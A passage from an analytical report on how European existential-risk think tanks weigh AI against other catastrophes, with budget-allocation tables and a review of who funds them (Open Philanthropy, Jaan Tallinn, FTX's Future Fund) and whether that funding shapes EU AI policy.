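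Forecasts of extinction are weak. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) explains in *Extinction of the human species* that every possible cause either has had a very low probability in the past or has no precedent. RAND (2024) assessed six catastrophic risks for the US government and gave likelihoods only where it thought this was feasible.

Weak forecasts are a poorer argument for breadth than they seem, because uncertainty about AI can be a reason to spend more on it. Someone who cannot decide between Ord's 10 per cent for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent might give each equal weight. The average is 5.2 per cent, about half the high estimate but nearly 14 times the low one. Breadth also needs a limit, since no organization could work on all 153 possible crises in the longest list that Jehn found.

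### How the best use of a budget changes

Suppose a donor has €10 million to divide between AI and all other existential risks. In each area the best projects are funded first, so four times the money achieves only twice the reduction in risk. If money is equally effective in both areas, the donor should divide it in proportion to the square of each area's probability of causing a catastrophe. If AI is twice as likely to cause one as all the other risks combined, it should get four times as much money, which means €8 million for AI and €2 million for the rest.

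Ord's estimates and the tournament's then lead to quite different budgets. The probability of other risks here is the total minus the probability for AI, which is only roughly right for medians.

| Estimate | AI | Other risks | Best spending on AI | Best spending if AI work is half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 6.7% | €6.9 million | €3.6 million |
| Specialists | 3% | 3% | €5.0 million | €2.0 million |
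| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.62% | €2.7 million | €0.9 million |

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 26 times the superforecasters', but the best AI budgets under the two sets of estimates differ by less than a factor of three, because Ord is also more pessimistic about the other risks. Halving the effectiveness of AI work changes Ord's budget almost as much as adopting the superforecasters' probabilities would. The effectiveness of work on each risk may therefore matter more to the budget than the probabilities people argue about.

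An organization's effectiveness depends partly on what others are doing. Jehn describes a 2020 study by Boyd and Wilson, who searched the UN's digital library and found that 69 per cent of explicit mentions of existential risk concerned nuclear war, while AI received little or no attention. An institute that raised AI in Geneva then would have been almost alone in doing so. The UN has since created a panel and a dialogue on AI but nothing similar for volcanic winter, so neglect is now a stronger reason to work on other risks than it was when the Simon Institute made its choice.

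Each of these budgets splits the money between areas, but that result applies to the field as a whole, not to each organization. Diplomats will learn more from five people who know AI well than from five who each know a little about a different catastrophe. As a small group, the Simon Institute can easily defend its choice, as long as other groups cover the remaining risks. A government has less excuse to specialize, because it has thousands of officials and must protect its people from all of these risks.

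### What would settle the disagreement

It would help to compare AI with other risks using the same definition of catastrophe, as the tournament did but the survey of AI experts did not. National risk assessments could do this more often. Jehn reports that researchers applied Switzerland's method to Australia and found that some global catastrophes cause far more expected harm each year than floods or fires do. Such comparisons still need a probability for AI, and the tournament's disagreement about it will persist until there is better evidence on whether developers can control highly autonomous systems. The case for working on AI first would weaken if developers had a reliable method of control and strengthen if promising methods repeatedly failed.

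The claim about shared institutions is easier to test. The EU could try its crisis plans in an exercise in which an AI system disrupts several countries' networks, and see which parts still work. If most did, general preparedness would deserve more of the money that now goes to AI.

The groups may also have moved for reasons that have little to do with these arguments, such as funding. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support* describes the institute as working on global catastrophic risks in general, but lists the grant under AI. This gives the institute an incentive to do more work on AI. The foundation in Stockholm, which has kept working on a broad range of risks, began with its founder's own fortune and had less need to please such donors.

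Other evidence points the other way. The Simon Institute blamed its early fundraising trouble mainly on its short record, not its broad scope. The Existential Risk Observatory was already counting articles about AI when it funded itself. Some donors do pay for broad work. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has a fund that tries to ease rivalry between the great powers because that rivalry affects nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American group that studies all these risks, ended 2024 with its smallest team ever, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2024). But one of its founders had left for a government job, and a small team alone does not show that donors had lost interest.

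Funders' preferences probably made the move to AI easier, but there is too little evidence to show that they caused it. The Simon Institute could clarify its own case by publishing which alternatives it considered in 2023 and whether any donor had asked for the change.

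## Who pays for this work, and whether it matters

The Global Challenges Foundation gets its money from its founder's fortune, the Institute for Futures Studies from Swedish public funds and research grants, and the Simon Institute largely from donors close to effective altruism. Critics say that a few rich Americans use groups like these to steer European policy on AI, a charge that fits some of the seven organizations much better than others.

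### Where the money comes from

The Institute for Futures Studies got its climate-ethics grant from Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for research in the humanities and social sciences. The Simon Institute has received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from the Future Fund, which gave away money from the crypto exchange FTX. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype.

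| Recipient | Source | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation | László Szombatfalvy | 2012 | SEK 500 million (about €57 million) |
| Institute for Futures Studies | Riksbankens Jubileumsfond | 2017 | SEK 40.93 million (about €4.2 million) |
| Institute for Futures Studies | Swedish government | Yearly | Part of the budget |
| Simon Institute | Future Fund | 2022 | $820,000 |
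| Simon Institute | Survival and Flourishing Fund | By mid-2022 | Over $380,000 |
| Simon Institute | Open Philanthropy | 2024 | $1,461,194 over two years (about €1.35 million) |
| Simon Institute | Jaan Tallinn | 2025 | $400,000 |
| Centre for Future Generations | Dreamery and Tanka foundations | From 2021 | Basic costs for five years |
| Centre for Future Generations | All income | 2025 | €5.58 million |
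| Existential Risk Observatory | Its founders | 2021 | Unknown |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2022 | Unknown |
| Swiss Existential Risk Initiative | Long-Term Future Fund | 2021 | Unknown; paid for four students |
| Pour Demain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Szombatfalvy's gift was about 40 times as large as Open Philanthropy's grant to the Simon Institute. If the foundation spends 4 per cent of such a sum each year, it has SEK 20 million to use without having to persuade anyone to renew a grant. CHERI paid its 21 fellows a total of about 126,000 Swiss francs in 2022, a little less than the Centre for Future Generations now spends in a week.

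The Centre for Future Generations spent €7,282,136 in 2025, more than half of it on staff. About €1.7 million of the total came from its reserves. According to the centre's *Our funding*, the Tanka Foundation and co-founder Steven Schuurman's Dreamery Foundation agreed to cover its basic costs for five years. That period is ending, so the centre is looking for more donors.

*Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum 2026), a study for the French government's planning office, scores 20 institutes on how varied their funding is. The score averages the number of funders and the number of kinds of funder, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Bruegel, an economics institute with 60 funders of five kinds, scores 1. The Centre for Future Generations, with three funders of one kind, scores 0.017. The centre now lists ten donors, including a British government research agency, and would score about 0.2. But the score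 counts a €10,000 donor the same as a €5 million donor, so the centre could have many small donors and still depend on Schuurman.

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, started the Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million. On 10 November its staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

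Groups still waiting for money from FTX had little hope of getting it. Those that had received some might have to return it, because American law lets the administrators of a bankrupt company reclaim certain earlier payments. A small group could therefore owe money it had already spent on salaries. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective-altruism projects, agreed to pay back about $27 million, everything FTX and its foundation had given it that year.

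By July 2022 the two funds had awarded the Simon Institute about $1.2 million, two thirds of it from the Future Fund. It is unclear how much of this the institute received or whether it returned any. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost funding. This helped some of them survive but made the field more dependent on Tallinn and on Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who finances Open Philanthropy with his wife, Cari Tuna.

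### The charge that American donors steer policy

The most detailed reporting is about Washington. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation from October 2023, found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through another non-profit. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a think tank at Georgetown University. Critics told Politico that this drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as bias and loss of privacy. They also thought the licences for advanced AI that some of these experts recommended would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from new competitors. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, though he promised to put any profit into his philanthropy.

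The known sums in Europe are much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $461,069 for Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in EU technology policy. Open Philanthropy's *Stiftung Neue Verantwortung* (2022) records €390,528 for the Berlin think tank now called interface. Three years later, interface published Soder and Oueslati's case for mandatory outside assessment of AI models.

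Tallinn supports several groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $336,000 for The Future Society, $328,000 for AI Standards Lab and a partner, and $311,000 for SaferAI, all of which have worked on the EU's AI rules. It also includes $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which, like the Simon Institute, made proposals for the UN's Scientific Panel. This overlap is a better reason for concern than the size of any single grant, because a diplomat who hears the same idea from the Oxford initiative and the Simon Institute may count it as two independent opinions, even though Tallinn helps fund both.

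Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's concern with catastrophe is gaining influence. If so, hiring may matter more than grants to think tanks, because these officials help decide what companies must do. But few people know how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities, and many of them trained in programmes that the same donors support, so an office that hires them will acquire such links even if nobody planned it.

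In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that longtermists receive "outsized resources" partly because their concerns suit AI companies. They reason that talk of extinction does not threaten a company's profits, because the profits continue if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it does not. They overlook the rules that such talk can produce, such as the AI Act's extra duties for the most capable models, which several companies fought hard against.

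Critics also disagree about whether effective altruism is too alarmist about AI or too close to the industry building it. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes how the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom". Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes nearly the opposite accusation. Tallinn's funding gives some support to both criticisms. He led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and his fund's 2025 list includes $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the kind of AI development Anthropic does.

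### What the donors and their grantees can answer

One answer to concerns about this funding is that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund publish the recipients and amounts of their grants, which is how critics know about many of the grants. The Centre for Future Generations names its donors, refuses money from political parties, and accepts no "primary funding" from governments or companies.

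Some of the people behind this funding are not named. Two of the six advisers who recommended Tallinn's $400,000 for the Simon Institute are anonymous. The Centre for Future Generations lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as a donor, but that foundation passes on money for many individuals, so the listing does not show who chose to give.

Another answer is that scientists without such donors share the concern, including members of the UN's Scientific Panel. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio is an imperfect example, because Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among the first donors to his laboratory LawZero in 2025. But he had already been warning about the risk for two years. Their money can also hardly explain why the panel's Chinese, Russian and Iranian members endorsed its warning.

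American donors differ in outlook. According to European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, the fund's partners include the American Hewlett Foundation and an initiative of The Omidyar Group, and many of the partners care mainly about social justice, democracy and human rights. Their pledge is nearly six times the combined grants the Simon Institute received from Open Philanthropy in 2024 and Tallinn in 2025. Dezernat Zukunft's *Ausbau des EMPN durch Förderung von Open Philanthropy* reports that Open Philanthropy has also given over $4.3 million to a German think tank that works on fiscal and monetary policy. Longtermism has prominent opponents in Brussels. CEPS (2024), one of the city's largest think tanks, called it a flawed philosophy and was glad that the AI Act does not mention human extinction.

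The groups' best answer is that technology companies spend far more.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry's lobbying of the EU | €151 million | Yearly, 2025 estimate |
| Centre for Future Generations, all programmes | €7.3 million | 2025 |
| Google, Microsoft and Meta to think tanks | Over €7 million | 2023 |
| American funders to 21 Brussels institutes | At least €4 million | 2024 |
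| Google to those institutes | About €1 million | 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy to the Simon Institute | About €0.7 million | Yearly average over two years |

The €151 million lobbying figure comes from two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Lobbyists declare their own spending in the EU's transparency register, so the total is only as accurate as their declarations. It also includes lobbying on subjects other than AI. If a tenth of it was spent on AI, and a quarter of the Centre for Future Generations' budget went to AI, the companies would still outspend the centre on AI by about eight to one.

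Estimates of American money in think tanks differ widely because they count different institutes. Follow the Money's *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe’s policymaking* puts the American share at a third of the most influential think tanks' funding. The Good Lobby's *What if US interest drives Brussels most influential think tanks* (2025) gives the amount as at least €115 million out of about €350 million. The total includes American institutions such as Brookings, which does most of its work elsewhere. Blum leaves those out and counts only contributions he could confirm, so his €4 million is a minimum.

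The companies' spending shows that these donors do not dominate EU technology policy as a whole. They could still dominate the small part that deals with losing control of AI, where most non-profit groups depend on the same few funders. Money is also a poor measure of influence. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes how Mistral, then a new company, put the former French minister Cédric O in charge of its EU relations. He was close to President Macron and helped turn the French government against rules for foundation models. Hiring him probably helped Mistral more than several well-funded reports would have.

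### Whether money changes what groups say

Donors can influence a field without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already agree with them. Blum finds no strict causal link between funding and research but sees a "framing effect". Researchers often seek money for projects they already want to do, and they can get it more easily for some subjects than for others. For the United States, the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* cites growing evidence of censorship as well as this kind of filtering. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from December 2023, quotes a biosecurity researcher who complained of an "epic infiltration" but would not be named for fear of losing funding. This is only one person's account, but a survey of published opinions would miss anyone who keeps quiet for the same reason.

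Tallinn's grants show this filter clearly. JuanGarcia (2025), in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, calculates that about $29 million, or 86 per cent of the money in the 2025 round, went to AI. The same round recommended $30,000 for ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. A young researcher who could work on either subject can see that there are more jobs in AI, even if no donor tells them what to study.

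Anyone claiming that money changes an organization's positions would first have to show that the change came after the money. The Simon Institute narrowed its work to AI in 2023, so Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant cannot have caused the shift, though the hope of such a grant might have. For interface, one would need to know whether its staff already favoured outside assessment before the 2022 grant.

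The FTX collapse offers a better test, because groups lost money for reasons unrelated to their views. If those groups then moved towards subjects the surviving donors preferred, and similar groups that had never relied on FTX did not, funding would be the likely reason. The comparison is needed because ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the bankruptcy and drew both kinds of group towards AI. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, although old grant lists and archived websites would probably supply enough data.

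### What each kind of money allows

An endowment gives an organization the most freedom. The Global Challenges Foundation can work on an unfashionable subject such as reform of the UN Charter for decades, even if no government takes it up. But no outside funder regularly asks whether the work is succeeding, and the foundation can keep following its founder's theory of what is wrong with the world after the evidence has stopped supporting it.

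Applicants for research grants must give more proof of quality, but not of influence. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond paid for seven years of research on climate ethics and published Arrhenius's final report, whose results in population ethics were mostly negative. A donor who wanted a policy change by a certain date would probably not have paid for that research. Such grants suit philosophers but are of little use to someone who has to respond to a draft law within two weeks.

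Direct state support depends on politics, as the history of the old Swedish Secretariat shows. EU money has a similar weakness. The European Policy Centre and CEPS rely heavily on it, and the Commission has recently redirected some of its grants. Public money can also change what recipients do, since groups that receive Commission operating grants tend to spend more on lobbying the European Parliament.

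Private donors can act faster and pay for advice to diplomats. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn both gave the Simon Institute grants for general support, so the institute could decide how to use them. It comes under pressure when it needs the next grant. According to the Vox article *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), Open Philanthropy has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. The Simon Institute's grant is less than 0.04 per cent of that, so ending it would make little difference to the donor, but the institute might have to dismiss staff.

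Blum considers varied, long-term funding without conditions the best protection for an organization's independence. Bruegel can get such funding because dozens of governments and companies want advice on the European economy. Far fewer will pay for work on human extinction, and a group that turned down its two or three willing donors to stay independent might have to close.
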